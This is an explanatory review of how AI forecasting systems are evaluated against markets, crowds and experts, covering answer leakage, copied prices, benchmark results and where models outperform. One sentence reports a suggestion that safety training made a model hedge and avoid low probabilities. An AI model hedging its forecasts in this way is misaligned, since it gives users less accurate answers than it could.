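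Measuring leakage requires an outside reference. One method looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff date, since accuracy from legitimate knowledge should decline gradually. Another compares the model with one that cannot have seen the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with two others that had later cutoffs, and found no significant drop at any of the four models' cutoffs. But this test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so it could easily miss leakage several times larger than a gain of 0.01. A separate comparison with forecasts that related models had made live found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, but only 60 of the questions came from before that date.

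**Date-filtered search results may still contain later information.** Developers often limit a search engine to pages from before a cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on about 390 resolved questions. With Google's date filter, 71% of questions returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date, and 41% returned a page that gave the answer directly. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages, and its grades matched human grades on 76% of a sample.

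Some pages had changed since publication, and others carried the wrong date. Other leaks were harder to spot. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned an article from 2016, but a list of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Omissions can also reveal the answer. For a question about a war between the US and Iran by 2024, the search found a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

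El Lahib and colleagues then gave a language model different sets of these pages. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. With the pages that leaked most, it was 0.108. The difference overstates the effect on an ordinary backtest, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model received the leaking pages without the clean ones. But an improvement of 0.13 is large enough that a few such questions could produce a false advantage. If 8% of a backtest's questions had this problem, the average score would improve by about 0.01.

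Newer backtests combine several safeguards against leaked answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a search engine's date filter, date limits on other tools, a language model that looks for content from after the forecast date, and a ban on the websites used to settle the questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) adds an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before the forecast date. It also uses a language model that screens live web pages without seeing the question or the answer, and this model rejected 16% of the pages.

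With the archive alone, models improved about four-fifths as much as they did with the archive and the web together, so most of the benefit of searching did not come from leaks. The best three models also scored slightly better than Polymarket's prices, but on only 54 questions, far too few to confirm a small advantage.

Leakage can also change how models rank. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on resolved questions from Manifold, a play-money market. On the main set of 208 questions, the average forecast of the small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than that of the large ones. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the gap was 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and a small model from Meta rose from fourteenth to sixth. The large models' more recent knowledge, rather than leaked answers, may explain some of these changes, and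 94 questions are too few for a precise ranking.

Live tests avoid all these problems, as long as someone records the forecasts before the outcomes are known. They do not prevent copying.

### Copied prices

A model that repeats the market price will score as well as the market. Paleka and colleagues point out that this makes some comparisons with human forecasters circular, because the humans' forecasts may have been in the model's training data or search results.

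ForecastBench provides the clearest example. In each round, half of its 500 questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The organisers record the market price ten days before forecasts are due and include it with the question. According to a statement from the benchmark's team, which Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted exactly the same number. It was nevertheless the best language model on the benchmark in October 2025, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported. (Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison.)

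Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get on these market questions by submitting the price unchanged. ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error from each forecaster's, using the price on the day forecasts are due. It then converts the average into an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores about 50. The scores in August 2026 were:

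| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price in the instructions, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| The market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from an experiment in which ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Including the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs. The typical model was little better than a coin toss without the price. Even when given the price, the typical model scored worse than the price alone, so its changes to the price made the forecasts worse overall.

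Dominus also tested whether each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions had beaten the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Before correction, two were significantly better. Cassi's system had a Brier score 0.022 lower than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' score was 0.017 lower (p = 0.017).

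Most of the 527 entries were clearly worse than the market and had little chance of a lucky win, so Dominus counts only the 90 that were not clearly worse. Chance alone would make about two of those 90 appear significantly better than the market, which is the number observed. It would be too harsh to assume that all 527 were exactly as good as the market, which would raise the expected number to about 13. Even with only 90 tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the best entry would be about 0.0006, and Cassi's p-value of 0.004 is well above it.

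Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for Cassi and the superforecasters still deserve attention because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison group from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system in its July report on parity with superforecasters after the system had already scored high on the leaderboard, and for that reason. Many of the forecasts behind that score were probably also in the August test. A cleaner test would use only questions that Cassi's system answered after the report.

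The superforecasters' result comes from only 57 resolved questions, all answered on a single day in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes comparisons with newer AI systems for still relying on this one round. The test also treats the questions as independent, so the result could look more certain than it is if a few events affected several questions.

Dominus's analysis, a forum post about one benchmark, describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were given, but it tested them against the price on the due date, which was ten days newer. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, so some entries may have improved on the price they saw and still counted as worse than the market. On the public leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries scored no better than the newer price, but only 204 scored no better than the older one.

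A system that simply looks up today's price will beat the ten-day-old one by almost 0.008, three-quarters of the gain in the sample-size example.

It is hard to prove that a particular system copied the market price. A forecast may match the price because the system found the same evidence as the traders, and outside teams do not publish what information their systems received. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations. An entry that scores worse than the market may still be useful in a blend of forecasts.

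To deal with copying, an experimenter can withhold the price and block prediction-market sites, as Wang and colleagues did. This shows what the model can do without the market. Paleka and colleagues instead recommend letting the model see the price and judging it only by how much it improves on that price. Their method is closer to how people would use a model in practice, but a model that sees the price may add less when its forecast is combined with the market's.

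### What a claim of advantage must show

Someone who claims that an AI forecaster beats a reference should be able to show that:

- the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known or, in a backtest, that any remaining leakage is smaller than the claimed gain;
- the reference forecast is from the same moment as the AI's, and it is clear whether the AI could see it;
- the average gain is well above its standard error, with related questions grouped together;
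- the result allows for every system and type of question that was tried, or holds on new questions chosen after the claim was made.

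## How AI forecasters compare with markets, crowds and experts overall

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as panels of proven human forecasters, who had been clearly ahead in mid-2025. These AI forecasters had also outscored nearly all the individual members of a large forecasting crowd. The evidence that they beat market prices is much weaker, although combining a market price with forecasts from some of them may be more accurate than using the price alone.

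### Experts

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison with experts in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Developers enter bots to compete for prize money, and ten experts, called Pros, answer some of the same questions. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the Pros answered 99 of them.

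To compare the Pros with bots, Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one forecast and the ten best bots' forecasts into another, using the median on yes/no questions. It chooses the ten bots by their results on questions the Pros did not answer, so lucky results on those questions do not inflate the bots' score in the comparison.

On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it just over 59%.

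| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Spring Results* reports the intervals for the scores up to spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer score with a p-value of 0.935, which implies the interval in the last row. The summer gap is the smallest so far, but its interval is nearly twice as wide as the spring one, so it is weaker evidence of parity. Pooling the two seasons puts the bot team about 1 point behind, give or take 3. That is a large change from Q2 2025, but either side could still have a small lead.

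The result applies to the ten best bots combined. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros' combined forecast. Individual Pros also remain hard to beat. Wilson reports that four of the ten Pros finished the summer ahead of every bot, and that Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

The software around the model accounts for part of the bots' progress. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run different models with the same simple instructions. One of them won the tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026 none reached the top ten.

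ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters instead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several systems had probably reached parity. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall, but its lead over these systems was no longer statistically significant. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading AI system, from Cassi, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A small but real human lead might also produce a p-value of 0.14, so the case for parity is stronger for Cassi than for the others.

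By May, AI systems had already caught up on the half of the questions from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. That is less surprising because looking up a lot of data helps with these questions. Cassi's system was one of the first two to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions, where competitors also see a recent price.

Bastani and colleagues note that the superforecasters and the newest models have no questions in common, because the human scores all date from July 2024. The benchmark therefore adjusts every score for question difficulty, and the comparison depends on how accurate that adjustment is. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

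Besides the date, Good Judgment objects to how the superforecasters worked in 2024. They worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while Good Judgment's own forecasters discuss questions and revise their answers. Earlier experiments found that teams were more accurate than individuals. The benchmark takes the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, which gives them the benefit of averaging but not of discussion. Good Judgment also argues that some of the market questions are really data questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

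The complaint about old human scores doesn't apply to FutureEval, because its Pros and bots answered the same questions in the same months of 2026. It also found near parity between them. Good Judgment cited the Pros' lead over the bots "by a large margin", which was true up to mid-2025 but not in either 2026 season. Good Judgment is still right that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. Neither project shows how AI systems compare with experts on events several years away.

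The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a direct comparison on ForecastBench. But Good Judgment expects the same problems if the superforecasters work as they did in 2024.

### Crowds

People and bots compete on the same questions each season in the Metaculus Cup. According to Astral Codex Ten, the spring 2026 Cup had about fifty questions on subjects such as elections in Nepal and a possible US attack on Iran. Humans finished first and second, and a system from the company Preseen came third.

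Bots were doing even better in the summer Cup, which was still in progress on 20 August 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places that day. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he is cautious about the results and compares them to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

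Rankings like these can make a bot look better than it is because most entrants answer few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them. Its simple predecessors ranked 37th of 51 such entrants in summer 2025 and 23rd of 42 that autumn. So an ordinary model with a news search was average among entrants who answered most of the questions, while the best purpose-built systems competed for first place.

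The Cups also rank individuals, so a high place does not show that an AI beats the crowd's average forecast. Third out of 1,130 is about the 99.7th percentile, similar to the 99.5th percentile that the Metaculus crowd's own forecast reached in a different contest in 2023. Luck also has a large effect on rankings based on fifty questions.

### Markets

Access to news greatly affects how AI systems compare with markets. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a backtest in which eight recent models answered questions as of 1 July, without access to prediction-market prices. The researchers measured accuracy on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50.

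Without search tools, every model scored below the market price on the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With search, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the market price already reflects public news, which a model without search cannot access. The sample is small, but search also improved scores across the full set of 287 questions.

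The models matched the market on those 54 questions, but they were not good forecasters on the rest. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of about 0.17 on the full set, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. With or without search, the models did worse on average than a 50% forecast on about a quarter of the questions.

Alur and colleagues used a much larger sample of 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. Their system was less accurate than the market price, but a blend of the two that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either alone. Their work dates from 2025, so newer models might do better.

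A third system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), is given the market price and tries to improve on it. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, BLF keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against an event, and updates both after each search. It makes several independent attempts at each question and combines the results.

On 200 ForecastBench market questions from late 2025, BLF scored 83.8 on the Brier Index and the market or crowd forecast scored 81.5. The difference was not statistically significant. BLF was ahead by 5.1 points in one of the two batches of questions and behind by 0.1 in the other.

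BLF did significantly better than its reference on 200 questions about data series, by 4.5 points. But that reference was a very simple statistical model, based only on how often similar questions had resolved yes in the past. BLF's overall score was significantly better than that of the combined references mainly because of this result.

A small change in design could also have a large effect. Without the running summary, the same model scored 78.9 on the market questions, lower than the score of the market price in its instructions. Adding the summary raised its score by 5.3 points but made no clear difference for another model, GPT-5.4. A system can therefore see a good price and still forecast less accurately than that price, as most entries on ForecastBench probably did in Dominus's analysis.

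Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test that compared forecasts by an AI system, the market and superforecasters of the Fed's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did about as well as the market, but its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is the September 2025 cut, which they gave a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, their forecast improved on its Brier score by only 0.0064 for that one meeting.

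### Do AI forecasters add information to the price?

Vaticinus Research found that standard models' forecasts added almost no information. It analysed 370,972 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions, from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. The average incremental log-likelihood, corrected for small samples, was about 0.001 nats, a gain like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60% to 60.06%.

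Newer models did no better. Those released by mid-2024 added 0.0014 nats on average, while those released in 2026 averaged −0.0024. The most accurate models were not the most informative either. OpenAI's o3 had one of the two best Brier scores when the rounds were pooled, but added no measurable information to the price.

By the same measure, superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, equivalent to raising a probability from 60% to nearly 66%. Vaticinus Research checked whether this was because they had answered easier questions. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models −0.003. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was wide, from 0.004 to 0.177, and all the human forecasts came from one round in July 2024.

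Part of the superforecasters' contribution may come from having more recent information. The price in this comparison appears to be the one ForecastBench records ten days before forecasts are due. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score 0.044 better than that price. Dominus found an advantage of only 0.017 over the price on the due date, on almost the same number of questions. The superforecasters may well have had information that the market price did not reflect, but 0.09 nats probably overstates how much.

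Alur and colleagues' blend had the opposite result to standard models. It lowered the market's Brier score by 0.005, a gain of 0.02 nats by a rough conversion. That is about twenty times the average gain Vaticinus Research found for models, but well below the gain it found for superforecasters. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Vaticinus Research | Alur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasters | 342 set-ups of standard models with fixed instructions, some with news articles | One system whose agents search repeatedly, with a supervisor |
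| Reference | Prices and crowd forecasts from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative | Prices from heavily traded markets |
| Type of test | Live forecasts | Backtest, with a smaller live test |
| Gain over the reference | About 0.001 nats | 0.005 Brier points, or very roughly 0.02 nats |

The choice of markets is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Heavily traded markets should be harder to improve on than a mix that includes play-money prices and crowd forecasts, but the gain was larger on the heavily traded markets.

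Search is a more likely explanation. Most of the standard models could not look for evidence themselves, while Alur and colleagues' agents chose each search after reading the results of the previous one. Among Wang and colleagues' eight models, those that read more pages gained more from search (rank correlation of 0.83), while accuracy without tools had little relation to the gain (0.24).

Vaticinus Research also found a sign of this in its own data. Outside teams' systems, many of which had search and other tools, added 0.0040 nats on average. But that result almost disappears if one round is left out, so Vaticinus Research treats it only as a hypothesis.

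Search may not always be necessary, since Tiwari and colleagues' models worked without it and still improved the reference forecasts when blended with them. But the questions included share prices as well as prediction markets, so the improvement does not necessarily mean that the models knew something market traders did not.

Leaked answers could also explain part of the disagreement, because leaks on a few per cent of a backtest's questions can produce a gain of 0.005. Alur and colleagues built a procedure to detect leaks. They also tested their system on markets that were still open, where leaks are impossible, and found it competitive with the market, but they describe the sample as modest.

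Both results can be right. Vaticinus Research averaged over hundreds of set-ups, most of them much simpler than the best systems of 2026, so its average is weak evidence of how much a well-built system with good search can add. But a single backtest is not enough to show that such systems reliably improve on heavily traded markets. A larger live test of several search-based systems, recording their forecasts and the market prices at the same moment, would settle more of the dispute than newer models alone.

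### What parity on average implies

Two forecasters with the same average score may still disagree on most questions. In the spring FutureEval comparison, the Pros won more often but the bots won by larger margins, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. That season's confidence interval implies that the score typically varied by about 18 points from one question to the next.

Ordinary disagreements of ten percentage points are enough to produce variation of this size, even if nobody could have known beforehand which team would be closer. For example, if the Pros forecast 60% and the bots forecast 50%, the bots score −18 if the event happens and +22 if it does not. The variation therefore does not show that either team had predictable strengths.

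Two forecasters with equal Brier scores are worth combining. The blending formula given earlier gives each half the weight, and the blend's Brier score is then lower than either one's by a quarter of their average squared disagreement. If they always differ by ten percentage points, the gain is 0.0025. This gain doesn't require knowing which forecaster is better on which question.

Knowing when the AI is better than the reference forecast (from a market, crowd or experts) could double the gain from averaging the two. Suppose the AI gives the true probability on half of the questions, the reference gives it on the other half, and they always differ by ten percentage points. Using either forecast throughout adds 0.005 to the lowest possible Brier score. Averaging them equally adds 0.0025, because the average is five points off on every question. Choosing the right forecast each time adds nothing,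 but it requires some sign of which one is right before the outcome is known.

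## The kinds of question on which models do better

A model's advantage is useful only if people can identify the questions where it holds before the outcomes are known, for example by their topic, the age of the market or the reference forecast itself. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find such signs. Its system, built around GPT-4, searched the news and combined six forecasts. On 914 questions from five forecasting sites and markets, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, clearly worse than the crowd's 0.149.

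Before that test, the researchers had searched 840 older questions for conditions that favoured the system. It did best relative to the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, when the question had opened recently, and when the search found at least five relevant articles. On the older questions where the crowd was unsure, the system scored 0.199 and the crowd 0.246 (lower is better). The system's results under the same conditions were much weaker on the test questions.

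| Test forecasts | System | Crowd | Blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| Early in the question's life | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| Five or more relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

The system's lead over the crowd on uncertain questions shrank from 0.047 on the older questions to 0.002 on the test questions. The crowd's score hardly changed, so the lead shrank because the system did worse. Leaked answers may explain part of the drop, because the older questions had all resolved before June 2023 and the models' training data may have included some of the outcomes. Every test question opened after the training cutoffs. Choosing conditions because they looked good on past questions also exaggerates their value.

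On the 22% of forecasts that met all three conditions, the system beat the crowd by 0.007, or roughly 1.5 standard errors. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the standard errors treat forecasts of the same question on different dates as independent. The blend did better than the crowd in every row. On the uncertain questions, the blend beat the crowd by 0.007, more than three times the system's margin alone.

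### Age, price and topic on Kalshi

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) looked for similar patterns in newer models. It had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets, 30 in each of five topics, at five points while each market was open. The models forecast both with and without web search, for a total of 15,000 forecasts, and never saw the market price. Half of the markets had less than about $35,000 in trades.

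The table gives Brier skill scores with search, so a positive number means that the model beat the market.

| When the model forecast | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models ahead of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the way through the market's life | +0.167 | +0.085 | 4 of 10 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.095 | 1 of 10 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.344 | none |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.595 | none |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.960 | none |
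| **Price at the time** | | | |
| Within 10 points of 50% | +0.301 | +0.217 | 7 of 10 |
| 10 to 20 points away | +0.074 | −0.001 | 2 of 10 |
| 20 to 40 points away | −0.188 | −0.433 | none |
| More than 40 points away | −0.692 | −1.069 | none |

Across all its forecasts, Claude did slightly worse than the market (−0.068). But it did better than the market on new markets and toss-ups, and anyone can identify these beforehand from a market's age and price.

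Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much of this is luck, but the uncertainty can be roughly estimated for Claude's +0.301 on toss-ups, which comes from 129 forecasts. Prices near 50% have a Brier score of about 0.25, so Claude improved on them by about 0.075. Assuming that gain had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across forecasts, its standard error would be 0.022 if all 129 questions were independent. But one market can supply up to five forecasts, so in the worst case they come from only 26 markets and the standard error is about 0.049. The gain is therefore between 1.5 and 3.4 standard errors above zero, without adjusting for Claude being the best of ten models.

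The models' lead on new markets may also come from news published after the opening price. Lee and colleagues required every market to resolve after October 2025, the latest training cutoff of any of the models. But half of the markets ran for 89 days or more, so many probably opened before that date, and a model's training data could include later news, though not the outcome. El Lahib and colleagues found that date-filtered search can also let through later pages. Claude's early lead depended on search, since it scored about −0.02 at opening without it. GPT-5.2 scored +0.125 at opening without search, so search cannot explain that lead, but later news in its training data might.

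Live forecasts avoid both problems and show a similar pattern. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) covers 1,367 Kalshi events, about three-quarters of them in sport. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached. The main results exclude forecasts from the last three hours, because by then getting news quickly matters more than judgment.

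In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) applied this in a live trial by having their AI system stop trading three hours before each event resolved. They also excluded markets on whether a public figure would mention a particular word or topic, because language models had done badly on them in earlier data.

**Topics.** In Lee and colleagues' data, Claude beat the market in sports (+0.294) and macroeconomics (+0.163). Like every other model, it lost in science and technology (−0.154), politics (−0.379) and financial markets (−0.609). Halawi and colleagues' system also came closest to the crowd in sports, at 0.175 against 0.171. But each of Lee and colleagues' topics has only 30 markets, and models beat the market in only five of the 50 combinations of model and topic. The advantages in sports and macroeconomics need testing on new markets before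 they are used in a gate.

Accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing which topics to give to models. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 25 yes/no questions on each of six topics, without search. The models got 84% to 88% right on geopolitics but only 48% to 60% on sports. Choosing by accuracy would mean using the models for geopolitics and the market for sports. But Claude beat the market by the widest margin on sports. The models may have been accurate on geopolitics only because the answers were easy to guess, in which case the market would get them right too.

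Web search improved every model's overall skill score, by between 0.14 and 0.59. Almost all of the benefit came from macroeconomics, where search raised the average skill score by 0.96, and sports, where it raised it by 0.39. In the other three topics, the average changed by less than 0.1. On politics, GPT-5.2 was level with the market without search (−0.005) but far behind the market with search (−0.484).

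In Karkar and Chopra's test, news generally improved forecasts in finance and sports and worsened them in entertainment and technology. They also found examples of how news can mislead a model. One question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model correctly answered no, but changed to yes after reading headlines that such tariffs were likely. Another question was when applications would open for MATS, an academic programme. Most of the news results were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered for the wrong event.

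When Claude disagreed strongly with the market, the market price helped indicate which of the two would be closer to the outcome. Claude differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of its 750 forecasts with search. In the 68 of these cases where the price was within 10 points of 50%, Claude was closer 81% of the time, with a skill score of +0.476. In the 81 where the price was more than 40 points from 50%, it was closer only 20% of the time, and its wins were too small to make up for its losses, with a skill score of −0.720.

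### Which references the models improved

Kalshi is only one kind of reference. Tiwari and colleagues used nine, covering 4,974 questions in total. Two are prediction markets and two are crowds. For the other five, the researchers built statistical forecasts of data series. They tested four language models that anyone can download and run, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family. The models could not search for information and did not see the reference forecast.

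For each source, Tiwari and colleagues used resolved questions to estimate how much weight to give the models, then applied those weights to later questions. The gains below are reductions in the Brier score of the recalibrated reference.

| Source of the reference | Questions | Reference's Brier score | Gain from adding the models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0004 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 |
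| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0037 | 0.0024 to 0.0051 |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 to 0.0044 |
| INFER, a crowd-forecasting site | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0048 | 0.0028 to 0.0067 |
| US economic statistics | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.0079 | 0.0031 to 0.0127 |
| Armed conflict data | 72 | 0.1549 | 0.0059 | −0.0006 to 0.0124 |
| Wikipedia data | 61 | 0.1409 | 0.0044 | −0.0011 to 0.0099 |
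| Weather data | 78 | 0.1501 | 0.0001 | −0.0005 to 0.0008 |
| Share prices | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.0003 | −0.0002 to 0.0009 |

The models reduced the reference's error by about 7% on INFER and 5% on Manifold, where people bet play money. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the measured reduction was 0.6%, and the true one may be zero. The models also barely improved on the reference for share prices, even though it was little better than a coin toss there, so large errors in a reference don't guarantee that a model can reduce them.

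Tiwari and colleagues then ranked the market and crowd questions by participation, meaning the amount of trading or the number of forecasters.

| Participation | Average weight on the models | Gain in a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| Second quarter | 0.15 | 0.0013 |
| Third quarter | 0.08 | 0.0007 |
| Highest quarter | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

They ranked each question only against others from the same source, so the difference between Manifold and Polymarket does not fully explain the trend. The trend also remained after they adjusted for how far ahead the forecast was made and how far the reference was from 50%. However, the gains in this second table are measured against the original reference, which was not recalibrated, so part of them may come from correcting badly calibrated prices.

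The results may also understate what better systems can do, since Alur and colleagues' search-based system received about a third of the weight even on heavily traded markets.

### Why the advantages appear there

**Thin trading** is the best-supported explanation. A price set by a few people can easily miss public information that a model has. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how concentrated trading was within each of Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets. In the markets with the most attention, trading was as concentrated as if about 75 equally active accounts had done all of it. In those with less attention, the equivalent number was between 10 and 23. Thin trading could also explain why models did best just after markets opened, since new markets have had little time to attract traders.

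**Slow updating** is a separate problem, and even a busy market may take time to react to news. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) followed Kalshi prices minute by minute through 1,438 professional basketball games. They estimated each team's chance of winning from the state of the game and the pre-game price. When that estimate moved by 10 percentage points, the market price moved by only about 6.4 points in the same minute, then tended to keep moving in the same direction for several minutes.

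Errors in the estimated lag could make the market look slower than it is, but the lag was larger when trading was thin, as expected if it is real. A lag of a few minutes cannot explain an advantage that lasts for weeks. Near the end of a market's life, traders have the advantage in speed because they react continuously, while the model forecasts only at set times.

Sometimes traders miss a detail for much longer. Gu and colleagues describe a contract on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April 2026. The price was 66% when Google's Gemini 3 lowered its forecast to 31%, because the order then in the news dated from 18 April, one day too early to count. The president signed none that week.

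In another case, Kalshi gave a 98% chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas in January. Less than half an inch had fallen by the 23rd, and the weather forecast implied a total of at most 1.5 inches. The market also gave a higher probability to more than three inches than to more than two, even though any total above three is also above two. Gemini 3 forecast 22%, and the total stayed below two inches. Gu and colleagues chose these cases because the models were right. In their data, most forecasts that differed from the market price by more than 50 percentage points were wrong.

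**Markets have more room for error near 50%**, and this arithmetic explains part of the pattern. If the market is calibrated, a forecaster who knew every outcome could lower the Brier score by 0.25 on questions priced at 50%, but by only 0.0475 on those priced at 5%. The same mistake therefore lowers the skill score much more when the market is confident. A model that forecasts 23% when the true chance is 5% adds 0.032 to its Brier score, which gives it a skill score of −0.68, about the same as Claude's on near-certain markets. Halawi and colleagues noticed that their system rarely gave very low probabilities, and suggested that safety training had taught the model to hedge.

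Grouping questions by the market's price also favors the model on toss-ups. If every price in a group is near 50%, the prices cannot separate likely events from unlikely ones. A model that can separate them will beat the market, provided its forecasts aren't too extreme. The market would have had the same advantage if Lee and colleagues had instead picked the questions on which Claude's forecast was 50%. The result can still be useful, because no model could separate likely from unlikely events among the toss-ups if prices already reflected all the information it used.

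These explanations overlap, since a new market often has few traders and a price still near 50%. Lee and colleagues do not show how models did when prices were near 50% late in a market's life, or far from 50% in a new market, so their results by age and by price may be largely the same finding. Tiwari and colleagues' adjusted analysis is better evidence that participation itself matters.

### Weak references or strong models?

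Poor references don't fully explain why models do better on these questions. The ten models in Lee and colleagues' test were measured against the same prices, but their skill scores on toss-ups ranged from +0.301 to −0.123, so only some of them could improve on a weak price.

A flawed market price did not let models do better on politics either. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* finds that prices in political markets are persistently too close to 50%, but every model in Lee and colleagues' test still did worse than the market on politics. Simple miscalibration also doesn't explain the gains on Manifold and INFER, because Tiwari and colleagues corrected for it first.

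The objection does matter when a better reference is available. If Polymarket has a contract on the same event as a Manifold question, looking up its price might improve the Manifold forecast as much as a language model would. Tiwari and colleagues did not test this. Their results show how much the models add to each reference alone, and the models may add less to everything a forecaster could look up.

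An AI system's advantage over a market may shrink over time. If AI systems can find errors in prices, traders can use them to bet against those errors until they shrink. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites a 1980 argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that some errors should remain, because gathering information costs money and nobody would pay for it if prices already reflected everything. AI lowers that cost, so the remaining errors should become smaller without disappearing.

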